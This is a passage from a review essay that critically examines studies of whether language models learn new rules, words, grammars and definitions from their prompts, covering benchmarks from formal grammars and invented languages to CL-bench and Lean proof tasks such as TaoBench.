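De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested whether models can learn a whole rule from the prompt, using nine tasks whose answers a program can check. One task was to decide whether a string of the letters a, b and c contained "abcabb". Another was to decide whether the second half of a string was the reverse of the first, with symbols such as "gfx" and "ltintprk" in place of letters. Others involved parity (whether a string has an even number of zeros), mazes, and the balance left in a vending machine. Four models made 1.89 million predictions each, with between 0 and 100 examples in the prompt. De Wynter deliberately mislabelled 5% of the data, so a model that had learned a rule perfectly would score 95%.

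This study defines learning more strictly than the label experiments do. Its definition comes from the theory of probably approximately correct learning, in which a learner must, with high probability, keep its error below a set limit. In de Wynter's version, the error must stay below the limit even when the test items come from a different distribution than the examples, so a model that does well only on strings like those in its prompt has not learned the task.

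Accuracy generally improved with more examples, and the best averages usually came with 50 to 100, many more than the handful often thought sufficient. The differences between models and between styles of prompt also shrank. On one maze task, when the prompt had no instructions, average accuracy rose from 9% with two examples to 77% with 100. The 9% is well below chance because de Wynter counted replies in the wrong format as errors, so part of the improvement came from learning the format.

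De Wynter also replaced the instructions with random words. If a model still succeeds, it must have obtained the rule from the examples.

| Task | Best average accuracy | Best with random words as instructions | Best conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains "abcabb" | 94% | 92% | 87% |
| Parity | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Completing a maze path | 77% | 74% | not tested |
| Operations on a stack of symbols | 73% | 56% | 72% |
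| Reversal | 61% | 51% | 72% |

On the first three tasks, meaningful instructions added little once there were enough examples. This result is better evidence of task learning than results with arbitrary labels, because no familiar category such as "bad review" separates the strings. On reversal, the models scored 51%, which is what guessing would give, so they seem to have learned nothing from the examples alone. The comparison with conventional methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training strings, is less informative because those methods had 2,000 training items, while the prompts held at most 100.

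As with "drosk", success doesn't distinguish learning a new rule from recombining known operations.

Some of the benefit of examples had little to do with their labels. When de Wynter gave GPT-4o only negative examples, its average accuracy was at least as high as with the original mixture. Examples of one class cannot show how the classes differ, so the instructions, the format or the inputs must have helped, much as in Min and colleagues' experiment.

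De Wynter shifted the test distribution by changing the probabilities in the programs that generated the strings. Accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples. The average decline was slight for most styles of prompt. For chain-of-thought prompts, which lead the model to write out intermediate steps, it was about three times as steep as for prompts with examples alone. Chain of thought had also been the best style on four of the nine tasks. A model that copies the steps of its worked examples may do very well on similar strings but make mistakes when a longer string requires different steps.

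De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is mathematically a form of learning but not a robust one, since models rely on statistical regularities in the prompt instead of the relations that define the task. The shift in distribution does not isolate that cause, because in the reversal task it also raised the average string length from 86 characters to 567, and models had to answer almost immediately except in the chain-of-thought condition. A person who understood reversal would also make mistakes if asked to judge 567 characters at a glance. The steeper decline with chain of thought supports the conclusion better, because there the models could work through the string before answering.

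De Wynter also argues from the uneven results across tasks. Finding "abcabb" and checking a route through a maze both belong to the simplest class of problems in the theory of computation, but the best averages on the two tasks differed by 31 points. One might expect a general-purpose learner to do equally well on both. However, the class only describes the kind of machine that can solve a problem, and problems within it can differ greatly in how hard they are to infer from examples.

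The worst result came from the one task without a yes-or-no answer, which was to calculate the balance left in a vending machine. Average accuracy never rose above 16%, and more examples hardly helped. De Wynter takes this to mean that the models were completely unable to learn the task. But a model that understood what to calculate could get the same scores by making arithmetic errors, and de Wynter notes that the way these models split numbers into tokens may impair their arithmetic.

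As a check, de Wynter ran five of the tasks on a small language model with random weights. It produced gibberish and scored zero on all five, so the ability to use examples comes from training. But the study provides no evidence about which stage of training produces this ability, because the four main models (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral and Phi-3.5) were all post-trained. These models date from 2023 and 2024. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, but conjectured that they would do better and still be sensitive to shifts.

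### Random tokens and the course of training

Base models are more informative about next-token prediction. *Illusion or Algorithm?* (Niu, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) tested several of Meta's LLaMA models and the Pythia models. Pythia is a family of base models with 14 million to 12 billion weights, and its developers saved copies throughout training. Most of the tasks used randomly chosen tokens, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

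The simplest task was copying. The prompt contained a run of random tokens followed by a target token, then some unrelated tokens, then the same run again. The model had to produce the target. Pythia models with at least 410 million weights did so 93% to 100% of the time. This rules out the simplest form of the interpolation account, in which the output depends on a stored passage resembling the prompt. But induction heads can do this copying, and it does not require the model to learn a new rule.

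Niu and colleagues then chose tokens from different parts of the model's vocabulary. The program that builds the vocabulary generally adds common fragments of text first, so a token's position in the list is a rough guide to its frequency. Models copied rare tokens less accurately, with a correlation of about −0.7 between accuracy and position. Copying appeared abruptly between steps 512 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run, and it improved on common tokens first. The gap between common and rare tokens narrowed until about step 20,000, then stayed roughly constant. The gap was similar across model sizes, so they think further scaling is unlikely to close it.

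They conclude that in-context learning is neither memorisation nor a symbolic algorithm, which would work equally well on any token. The claim that it isn't memorisation is well supported, but whether it is an algorithm depends on how strictly one defines the term. A model represents each token by a list of numbers that it learns in training, and those numbers are probably less precise for a token it has rarely met. A general matching procedure would then make more errors on rare tokens, just as a person makes more errors copying unfamiliar characters than familiar letters. The correlation is good evidence that the procedure is imperfect, but weak evidence that there is no general procedure.

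Other tasks did require the model to infer a rule. In one, each example listed four random tokens and then repeated the token from a fixed position, and the model had to do the same with a new list.

| Position to repeat | Pythia-12B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 77.8% | 87.8% |
| Second | 22.4% | 40.0% |
| Third | 29.7% | 33.8% |
| Fourth | 90.1% | 99.1% |

Picking one of the four tokens at random would score 25%, so Pythia-12B did no better than chance on the second position and only slightly better on the third. People can usually infer the rule "repeat the second item" from a few examples. With reversed labels, a model's failure could be due to the labels' usual meanings, but that explanation is hard to apply here because random tokens have no usual order. This is a limit on what these base models learned from examples, though both are small by current standards.

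Post-training can weaken even copying. In a version of the task with ten random tokens inserted into each occurrence of the run, LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 93.7% and its instruction-tuned version scored 73.0%. Experiments on assistants may therefore underestimate what training on prediction alone produces.

Niu and colleagues also tested whether Pythia could swap two stored facts. In one example, the prompt says that Canada and Germany swap capitals and that Canada's capital is now Berlin, and the model has to complete the sentence with Germany's new capital. The correct answer, "Ottawa", does not appear in the prompt and contradicts what the model learned about Germany. This ability developed later than copying and fluctuated considerably during training, while the ability to translate single words from examples improved gradually. Swapping facts is closer to using a definition than copying is,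 because it combines stored knowledge with an instruction to override it.

### Extrapolation from training, directed by context

In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) propose a general account that would explain both the successes and the failures. They argue that a language model extrapolates from "priors" it absorbed in training, and that the prompt directs it to the relevant ones. This "context-directed extrapolation" is close to task recognition, but it allows the model to go some way beyond the tasks it has stored.

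They contrast their view with the claim that models are "stochastic parrots", which only produce statistically likely text. Their counterexample is the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", which a model completes with 12, although 11 is by far the most common continuation of "8 + 3 =". This shows that the model's answer doesn't depend only on the last sum. But 12 is the most probable continuation of the whole prompt, so the answer is consistent with next-token prediction.

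Their best evidence comes from tasks whose surface changes while their structure stays the same. In one experiment they cite, GPT-4 found a valid plan for rearranging coloured blocks in 35.6% of problems. When the experimenters consistently replaced terms such as "blue block" with unrelated words or codes, its success rate fell to 0% with no examples and 2% with one. The underlying problem was the same, so a model that had worked out its structure from the prompt should have done about equally well. Similarly, models that could add in base 10 did much worse in base 9. We would expect both results if models depend on familiar versions of a task. GPT-4 is now an old model, but Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues note that such failures persisted in the reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1.

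They also cite about 1,000 experiments on post-trained models, which found considerable overlap between the tasks these models could do without examples and the tasks models could do with examples. This suggests that instruction tuning mainly makes it easier to direct a model towards abilities it already has, which would make base models even more important to the dispute.

The account fits the experiments by Niu and colleagues, which show a graded dependence on the training data. This support is not independent, because Tayyar Madabushi co-wrote both papers and the position paper relies on the experiments. The results also call for a clearer definition of "extrapolation". No training text contained the random sequences that Pythia copied, so training supplied a general way of copying and the prompt supplied all the specific content. If applying a general operation to new content counts as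 extrapolation from priors, the account is compatible with task learning, as is the view that models recombine known operations.

De Wynter's results partly support the account. The difference between strings of ordinary letters and strings of nonsense symbols is in the expected direction, but the two tasks also had different rules. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues also claim that models can perform tasks only in ways that closely resemble the examples. Performance declined more sharply with chain of thought, which is consistent with this claim, but it declined only slightly on average in the other conditions, which suggests that the resemblance need not be very close.

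Their discussion of reversed labels is too simple. They write that in-context learning still works when an experimenter reverses the labels, and that arbitrary labels do not affect a model's ability to classify reviews. Wei and colleagues found this only in sufficiently large models, while small ones kept to the usual labels or lost accuracy. The correction helps the general position because it shows how strong the priors can be. It also raises the question of why larger models, which presumably learned the usual meanings better, abandon them more readily.

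The main weakness of the account is that it can explain almost any result after the fact. If a model succeeds, one can say the prompt directed it to a suitable prior. If it fails, one can say the prior was missing or the prompt did not direct the model to it. Predicting a result requires measuring how far the task is from the training data without relying on whether the model succeeds. Token frequency provides such a measure for copying, but nobody has an equivalent for rules or concepts.

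Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues do make one claim that is easier to test, which is that when a prompt contains examples, its writer has already made the important generalisation and the model only has to recognise it. They reserve the word "apply" for using knowledge on a new set of items when nobody has pointed out what the items have in common. This objection is somewhat persuasive for the label experiments, where the examples show the distinction that the model must use. It is less persuasive when a prompt gives only a definition, because the model then has to work out how the definition applies to a case such as Carla's spoon.

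## Invented words, languages and rules

A prompt can teach a new word by defining it or by giving examples of it. A model given a definition has to work out which cases the word covers, while a model given examples has to work out the meaning, and usually several meanings fit. Suppose a prompt says that a spoon still in its box is a drosk and that the spoon Ben eats with every day is not. These examples fit both the definition of a drosk and "unused spoon". If the model then gives the wrong answer about Carla's spoon, which she uses only to measure paint, it may still have learned everything the examples could teach. The same answer would be a mistake if the prompt had given a full definition.

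Researchers have tested both kinds of teaching, with material ranging from one invented word to manuals of tens of thousands of words. Wrong answers become harder to interpret as the material grows, because a model may have failed to learn a rule, or may have learned it but made a mistake while applying it repeatedly.

### Single words

In the sentence "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence", the word "they" means the councilmen. If "advocated" replaces "feared", it means the demonstrators. Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, and *WINODICT* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2023) turned 496 such sentences into a test of word learning. It replaced the key word with an invented one, so that "they feared violence" became "they plested violence", and supplied a dictionary definition of "to plest" as being scared of something or wanting to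 avoid it. The test scores a model by putting each candidate in place of "they" and comparing the probabilities the model gives to the rest of the text.

The sentences came from two collections, the original Winograd set and a larger one called WinoGrande. The table gives the accuracy of the largest PaLM model with five solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

| Key word | Definition | Winograd | WinoGrande |
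|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Original | before the sentence | 85.5% | 74.0% |
| Invented | none | 52.0% | 51.9% |
| Invented | before the sentence | 72.2% | 62.7% |
| Invented | after the sentence | 78.6% | 68.5% |
| Familiar word, new meaning | before the sentence | 66.1% | 60.8% |
| Familiar word, new meaning | after the sentence | 75.6% | 60.4% |

PaLM scored close to chance without the definition, so its training data and the rest of the sentence were not enough to work out the answer. When given the definition, it did clearly better than chance but worse than people, who scored 91.7% and 83.3%.

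Eisenschlos and colleagues report their main results with the definition placed after the sentence, which gave higher accuracy. In that order, part of the score depends on the probability the model assigns to the definition given the sentence, which is closer to guessing a word's meaning from context than to learning the word and then using it. Placing the definition first tests learning better, but it also lowered accuracy on ordinary words by 10 to 12 points. PaLM had already learned those words, so about half of the 23-point gap between the original sentences and the invented words comes from the prompt format.

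Familiar words with new meanings were harder than invented words in all four comparisons, by 2 to 8 points. The theory of competition between memory and context predicts this. The largest GPT-3 model also scored above chance, at 72.9% and 61.3% with the definition last. PaLM and GPT-3 were both base models, so next-token prediction was enough to teach them to make some use of a definition.

However, the experimenters copied each definition from an existing word, so the test requires little more than attaching a new name to an old concept. A model could recognise the definition of "plest" as that of "fear" and treat the two words as synonyms. To check for this, the experimenters wrote 20 sentences around meanings for which English has no single word, such as wearing a piece of clothing for the first time. PaLM scored 76% on these and GPT-3 scored 68%, similar to their scores on the main test.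 But 20 sentences is a very small sample, and a model can sometimes answer correctly with only an approximate meaning. In the clothing example, it must decide whether a speaker who can't wait to do this to her new dress loves or hates it. A model that took the invented word to mean "wear" would choose correctly.

In *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024) instead taught a word through examples. Their prompts introduce the word "bnik" and then give labelled cases. In one illustration, Alice has 3 of 10 apples, which is not "bnik of the apples", and then 10 of 15, which is. The model has to decide whether 10 of 20 is "bnik of the apples". If "bnik" means "more than half", the answer is no, and if it means "more than five", the answer is yes. Both meanings fit the two labelled cases, so the real prompts contained 20, ten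 positive and ten negative.

The experimenters generated the meanings from a small set of logical and arithmetical operations, and measured a meaning's complexity by the number of operations in its shortest formula. "Less than 5" needs one operation and "between 5 and 10" needs three. As the number of operations rose from one to five, average accuracy fell from 90% to 74% for Qwen2-72B, an open model from Alibaba, and from 83% to 66% for Google's much smaller Gemma 2-9B. No model could have stored the meaning of "bnik", because that meaning changed from one set of prompts to the next.

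Applying one of these meanings takes only a few comparisons, so most errors probably came from inferring the wrong meaning. But even an ideal learner would need more evidence to find a complex meaning, because more formulas fit the examples as the formulas get longer. Wang and colleagues did not calculate how well an ideal learner would do with 20 cases, so 74% could be close to the best possible score or far below it. A model can also score well without finding the exact meaning. If "bnik" means "between 20 and 60", a model that has learned only "more than 20" will get every positive case right and some of the negative ones. All the models were instruction-tuned, so the experiment provides no evidence about next-token prediction alone.

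### Languages described by rules

A prompt can also describe a whole language without giving any examples of it. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) did this with small invented languages, designed so that correct output would look unlike ordinary text. In one task, the prompt listed letter pairs that are rare in English, described them as the building blocks of a new language, and asked for a story of about 20 sentences in it.

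Rare letters might turn up in the story only because they were in the prompt. The researchers therefore used two other prompts. One listed the same pairs but asked for an ordinary English story, and the other asked for a story without listing any pairs. They ran each prompt 50 times on each model and measured what share of the letter pairs in the output came from the list.

| Model | No list | List, ordinary story | List as a new language |
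|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| Qwen, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Llama (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

These are median shares. For the first three models, the researchers removed any surrounding commentary from the output before calculating them. The instruction accounted for nearly all of the difference in those models, which is good evidence that they were not just echoing the prompt. It is weaker evidence that they learned a language, because a meaningless string of rare pairs would score just as well.

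Llama is the most important model for the question about next-token prediction, and it hardly followed the instruction. The small difference between its last two columns could easily be due to chance. Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that even base models do more than repeat surface patterns, but the story task gives that claim little support.

Llama did better on another task, which required a second verb alongside each ordinary verb, marked with the letters "qw". In one version, the second verb also had to be unrelated in meaning to the first. All the models produced some double verbs, and the paired verbs were less similar in meaning when the rule required unrelated ones. Copying from the prompt would not explain that difference.

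The hardest tasks were translations into the invented languages. On one of them, every model's answers were closer to the correct translation than random strings were. This is a low standard, since copying words from the prompt might be enough to meet it. Copying is a much weaker explanation for the exact translations that some models sometimes produced. In the most difficult task, some models gave exactly the right answer even though it had no characters in common with the prompt.

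To check for contamination, the researchers searched eight large training corpora for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found only one of the strings, in unrelated passages. The search does not rule out that a model was trained on similar puzzles, but it makes it very unlikely that the model recalled these particular answers.

Formal grammars allow a stricter test, because a program can determine the right answer in every case. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), gave models a grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. A tiny grammar of this kind might have these rules:

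- S → X Y
- X → V W
- V → k1, W → k2, Y → k3

The grammar generates a string by starting from S and replacing each symbol on the left of a rule with what is on the right. S becomes X Y, then V W Y, then "k1 k2 k3". The grammar cannot generate "k2 k1 k3", because no rule puts k2 first.

The researchers generated 200 grammars at random, with up to about 500 rules like the first two above, and tested strings of up to 50 symbols. There are so many possible grammars that a model is extremely unlikely to have seen any of these in training. The prompts contained no labelled strings, because a model might use superficial differences between the positive and negative examples instead of the rules.

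OpenAI's o3 did best, with 70.4% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 63.4%, o4-mini 59.2% and the full GPT-4.1 only 53.9%. Three small open models did no better than chance. The researchers ran OpenAI's models in April and May 2025, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

Most of the models did well on small grammars and short strings. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, correctly analysed a string of five symbols by trying every way of dividing it in two and looking for rules that could produce each part. Accuracy then dropped quickly, most steeply somewhere between 5 and 15 symbols, depending on the model. Petty and colleagues had GPT-5 classify the written reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models and found that they mostly applied the rules to short strings but turned to guessing as the strings grew longer. Some guesses relied on the length of the string,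 which is irrelevant.

The models had evidently understood how to use a grammar but failed to carry the method through. The work grows very quickly with the length of the string. A standard method considers every way of dividing every stretch of the string in two, which is 20 divisions for 5 symbols and 20,825 for 50. Checking 500 rules against each division takes 10,000 checks in the first case and over ten million in the second. No person could do ten million checks by hand, and shortcuts would reduce the work only partly. Failure on the longest strings is therefore hardly evidence about learning from the prompt.

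The size of the task does not explain everything, though. The models' reasoning was longest on fairly short strings, where it used only about a tenth of the available space, and it got shorter as the strings grew. The models were abandoning the task while they still had room to continue.

Petty and colleagues also trained two small Gemma models directly on the task. The training did not help, which they take as evidence that misunderstanding the prompt was not the main problem. But both models had performed at chance beforehand and may have been too weak for the task, so the result adds little evidence. All eight models in the main test were post-trained.

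### Languages learned from sentences

Natural languages have many more rules than these grammars, and the rules have exceptions. In *Machine Translation from One Book*, Tanzer and colleagues gave models a grammar book for Kalamang, a newly documented language thought to be absent from the models' training data. They reported that models could learn from the book how to translate between Kalamang and English.

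The book's roughly 500 pages contain explanations of the grammar and more than 1,000 translated example sentences. Aycock, Stap and colleagues measured the effect of each in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024). They scored translations with chrF++, which measures overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100. Adding the explanations to the example sentences raised the score by 0.7 points when translating into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 points when translating into English, but neither change was significant. Removing the translated sentences lowered scores by up to 8 points.

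The models were therefore learning from the book, but almost entirely from its examples. This may be partly due to the task, since example sentences supply words as well as grammar, and a score based on overlap depends heavily on getting the words right. A model could also translate fairly well by finding a similar sentence in the book and changing a few words. That would be a kind of interpolation, but it would still be learning from the prompt, because the sentences are in the prompt rather than stored in training.

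The result seems to conflict with those of Zimmerman and colleagues, whose models followed written rules without any examples. But their prompts contained only a few rules, and the models had to do exactly what those rules described. A translator with a grammar book must find the few relevant passages among hundreds of pages and work out how they interact. Models may well be able to use explanations when there are few of them but not when there are many.

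The International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, tests learning from examples alone. A typical problem gives some sentences in a little-known language with their translations, and contestants have to work out the grammar and then translate new sentences in both directions. One 2026 problem used Yélî Dnye, a language spoken in Papua New Guinea. In it, "nkéli dnye" means "English language", and contestants could work out that "dnye" means "language" because the word is also in the name Yélî Dnye.

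In *The IOL-AI Challenge*, Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues (2026) tested models on the five individual problems from that year's International Linguistics Olympiad. Members of the official jury graded five sets of AI answers by the rules they use for students, without knowing which model wrote each set.

| System or threshold | Jury score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 |
| Lowest gold medal | 70.0 |
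| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 |
| Lowest silver medal | 58.4 |
| Lowest honourable mention | 35.3 |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 |
| Top entry in a contest for small models | 5.9 |

Claude Opus 4.8 would have come fourth among 255 contestants. Earlier studies had consistently found that even the strongest models did poorly on such puzzles, so claims about what models cannot learn from a prompt can quickly become outdated.

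The problems were new, so no model could have seen the solutions. But all five languages have short Wikipedia articles and some have a few texts online, so Sánchez and colleagues tested how much the models already knew. When nine models had to pick real words of the languages from four options, Claude Opus 4.8 was right 52.5% of the time and GPT 5.6 Sol 75.0%, yet Claude solved the olympiad problems much better. Removing the languages' names and the background information lowered Claude's automatic score only from 60.1 to 57.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Across the models, only the Yélî Dnye problem became reliably harder, mostly because the language's name contains the clue. Prior knowledge of the languages therefore explains little of Claude's success.

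Applying the rules takes few steps in these short problems, so most of the remaining errors were failures to learn the whole system. In the Komnzo problem, for example, no model identified the separate element "-a-" that marked verbs in the less recent past. Models also explained the same feature differently in different parts of a problem. Gemini first gave an incorrect explanation of the colour terms of Yélî Dnye, then gave the correct one when asked directly in a later question how the terms are formed. The test partly caused this inconsistency, because the researchers prompted the models separately for each part, while a student works on the whole problem at once.

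Translating into Komnzo was also much harder for the models than translating out of it. A model can sometimes guess what a sentence means from a few words it recognises, but it needs every part of the rule to produce a correct verb. Similarly, a rough idea of a new word is enough to understand most sentences that contain it, so only an unusual case like Carla's spoon shows whether the model has learned the exact meaning.

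The olympiad results are among the best evidence that models can learn a complicated set of rules from a prompt. But the successful models were all post-trained, possibly on similar puzzles, so the results don't show whether next-token prediction alone is enough. Training on past linguistic puzzles did not improve performance in the contest for small models, but it may help larger models.

### Manuals, laws and experimental records

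Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built the benchmark CL-bench from much longer and more varied material. Experts wrote or altered the information in its 500 contexts, or took it from obscure sources. The contexts include the laws of a fictional country, a new programming language and records of physical experiments. A context and its task together average about 10,000 tokens and can reach 65,000. In the 1,899 tasks, a model has to use this information, for instance to decide a court case under the invented laws.

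One context is the manual for a fictional system of delivery drones. The user wants an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and tells the model to skip the safety checks with a command called "force_launch_override()". The manual contains no such command, and it requires an airspace request before any flight. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the invented command, but its alternative left out the airspace request and did not specify which drone to use or where to send it. The response scored zero because it met only two of the task's four requirements.

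The grading is very strict, because a model solves a task only if it meets every yes-or-no requirement that experts wrote for it, and tasks have an average of 16.6 requirements. The best model, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. The ten models, all released in 2025, averaged 17.2%. Dou and colleagues conclude that leading models are still remarkably poor at learning from context.

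The scores do not justify such a strong conclusion. If a model had a 92% chance of meeting each requirement, and the chances were independent, it would meet all of 17 requirements only about 24% of the time. Real requirements are not independent, so GPT-5.1's actual rate could be quite different, but a model could still score low on CL-bench after learning most of what a context contains. There is also no human score for comparison, and a careful person with the same manual might well overlook one requirement in 17.

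GPT-5.1 also did the grading. Its verdicts agreed with those of two other models more than 90% of the time, and human annotators who checked 100 verdicts found over 90% of them correct. This grading is accurate enough to show that the scores are low, but differences of one or two points between models mean little.

To test whether the tasks depend on their contexts, the researchers removed the contexts from 1,000 tasks and ran GPT-5.1 on them again. It solved 0.9%. Strict grading exaggerates the contrast, because a model without the context lacks details such as the required answer format, and a wrong format is enough to fail. But the difference between 0.9% and 23.7% is strong evidence that GPT-5.1 used information from the prompt in nearly all the tasks it solved. In some contexts, the experts had changed historical events or scientific definitions, so an answer from memory would have been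 wrong.

The researchers also classified the errors. GPT-5.1 ignored something relevant in the context in 55.3% of its failures, used something incorrectly in 61.5% and broke a format rule in 35.3%. Many answers contained several kinds of error. The better models ignored the context somewhat less often, but incorrect use was about equally common in all ten. These categories do not cleanly separate failing to learn a rule from failing to apply it. For example, Gemini left out the airspace request although it mentioned the relevant error code in its explanation, so it had probably read the rule but failed to act on it.

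Most models solved about 25% to 35% of tasks with contexts of up to 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% with contexts above 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at that length, solving 16.2%. As with RELIC, some of this decline probably comes from having to keep track of more material. Longer contexts may also contain harder rules, and the study did not vary length while keeping the rules the same. Raising GPT-5.1's reasoning setting from low to high increased its score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

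CL-bench also allows a rough comparison between learning from stated rules and learning from data. In three of its four categories, the context states the rules or procedures, while in the fourth the model has to find patterns in data or work within a simulated environment. Models averaged 11.8% in the fourth category, about six points lower than in the others, and Dou and colleagues infer that discovering rules is harder for models than applying them.

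The detailed results make this less clear. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score. The tasks that lowered the average involved observational data, of which it solved 16.8%, and simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%. Simulations often require a model to follow many interacting rules, which is a different skill from discovering a rule. This category also had the longest contexts, averaging 16,700 tokens, and longer contexts lowered scores across the benchmark.

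Some stated rules were also harder to use than others. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that required finding and applying the right provision in a set of regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Most models solved fewer than 15% of the tasks with new mathematical systems. A mathematical definition is usually shorter and more precise than a regulation, so the difficulty may come more from the number of steps needed to prove anything from the definition than from learning it.

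## Proof tasks on new definitions

The low scores on CL-bench's new mathematical systems could mean that models fail to learn a definition, or that they learn it but fail to complete the proof. Proof tasks can help separate the two. A mathematical definition fixes exactly what follows from it, so nobody has to judge whether an unusual case counts, as they might with the definition of a spoon. A proof also shows how the model used the definition, and unlike a yes-or-no answer, a valid twenty-line proof is very unlikely to be a guess.

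Lean is a language for machine-checked mathematics. Most Lean proofs consist of tactics, which are commands that carry out a step or search for one. Lean can grade proofs because its checker accepts a proof only if every step follows, but it cannot verify that a definition means what its writer intended. If a definition made every sequence count as convergent, many theorems would become trivial, and Lean would accept their proofs.

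### Familiar mathematics in unfamiliar definitions

*TaoBench* (Taylor, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 150 exercises from a Lean version of Terence Tao's textbook *Analysis I*. Tao builds many basic objects of analysis, such as numbers and limits, from scratch instead of using the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's standard library. Each model received an exercise with the definitions needed to state it. The researchers also paired each exercise with an equivalent in Mathlib's definitions, so that the two versions would differ in their definitions but hardly in their mathematics. Reviewers graded 108 pairs as fully equivalent and 31 as nearly equivalent, and corrected the other 11.

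| Model | Attempts | Tao's definitions | Tao's definitions withheld | Mathlib's definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2-32B | 128 | 49.3% | 30.0% | 72.7% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 128 | 41.3% | 29.3% | 69.3% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 128 | 37.3% | 27.3% | 70.7% |
| Kimina-Prover-8B | 128 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8 | 52.0% | not tested | 64.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8 | 47.3% | not tested | 70.0% |
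| Gemini 3 Pro | 8 | 46.0% | not tested | 60.7% |

The first four models are specialised provers trained heavily on Lean proofs, and the other three are general models. The scores are pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, and they depend strongly on k. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would solve it about 8% of the time in 8 attempts and 72% of the time in 128. The general models would therefore probably score higher with as many attempts as the provers.

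The specialised provers' average fell from 63.5% with Mathlib's definitions to 37.6% with Tao's. This average counts DeepSeek's prover twice, once with written reasoning and once without. The fall is about 26 percentage points, or about 41% of the Mathlib score, though Taylor and colleagues describe it as roughly 26%.

The gap between the two versions grew with the number of Tao's own definitions an exercise needs. On the 35 exercises that need none, the models averaged 67.1% on Tao's version and 68.1% on Mathlib's. On the 34 that need ten or more, they averaged 6.4% on Tao's version and 53.4% on Mathlib's. The researchers conclude that current models struggle to apply definitions that differ from Mathlib's, even with the definitions in the prompt.

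They also suggest that such definitions can be "actively harmful", but in their own results every prover did better with the definitions than without them. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 28 more exercises with them. Nearly all of these must be among the 115 exercises that have local definitions, so the definitions enabled it to solve about a quarter of that group. This is decent evidence that the prover used information from its prompt, though the test demands little, because a model that has never seen Tao's notation can hardly write valid Lean about it.

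### The cost of losing a library

Mathlib supplies lemmas (small proved results) as well as definitions, and Tao's version lacks many of these lemmas. One exercise states that if P(m + 1) always implies P(m), and P(n) is true, then P(m) is true for every m up to n. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B proved the Mathlib version in 64 of 128 attempts and Tao's version in none.

Tao defines addition by recursion on the first number, and m ≤ n means that n = m + a for some a. A natural proof needs two facts, m + 0 = m and m + (a + 1) = (m + a) + 1. Neither follows directly from the definition, because the recursion is on m, so the prover must prove each by a separate induction. Mathlib already contains both facts. A prover that can use Tao's definition correctly could still fail because it has to prove elementary arithmetic facts first.

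In the published results for each chapter, set theory accounts for 83% of the specialised provers' total drop in score, though it has only 64 of the 150 exercises. The provers averaged 26% there with Tao's definitions and 76% with Mathlib's, compared with 46% and 54% across the other nine chapters. On continuous functions, the models did slightly better with Tao's definitions. The provers therefore don't fail on every definition from outside Mathlib, and the collapse with ten or more definitions may partly reflect which chapter those exercises came from.

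GPT-5.1 also did much better on Tao's set theory than the specialised provers. It solved 41 of the 64 exercises in eight attempts, while Goedel-Prover-V2-32B solved 25 in 128 attempts. The two were almost equal on the Mathlib versions, with 51 and 52. Heavy training on one library may make a model less likely to follow another set of definitions. O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *MatheMagic* when they changed the rules of arithmetic and gave models 64 examples of the new rule. A general Qwen model with 7 billion weights answered 34.7% of the questions correctly, and the version trained further on mathematics answered 20.4%.

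The exercises in Tao's book also use unfamiliar formulations of known ideas, so success on them could come from task recognition. One exercise is the squeeze theorem, which says that a function trapped between two others with the same limit has that limit too. Tao defines convergence by the usual textbook condition on distances, while Mathlib uses a more abstract notion called a filter. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved Tao's version in 2 of 128 attempts and Mathlib's in none. The model could have recognised the textbook definition and recalled the textbook proof. Tao's Lean code is also public on GitHub, so some models may have trained on it.

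The comparison between the two versions therefore measures the combined effect of having to learn the definitions and having to work without ready-made lemmas. An experimenter could separate these effects by adding proved lemmas to Tao's version or by forbidding Mathlib's lemmas in the other.

### Definitions, lemmas and worked proofs

Two other benchmarks measure how much lemmas help. In *TheoremBench*, Pham, Karimov and colleagues (2026) tested provers on classical theorems, first with the theorem alone and then with the earlier results that its proof uses added as assumptions. These lemmas helped some provers much more than others. Within 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B proved 5.3% of the theorems without them and 26.3% with them. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B improved from 5.3% to 12.3%, while an older Goedel model stayed at 3.5%.

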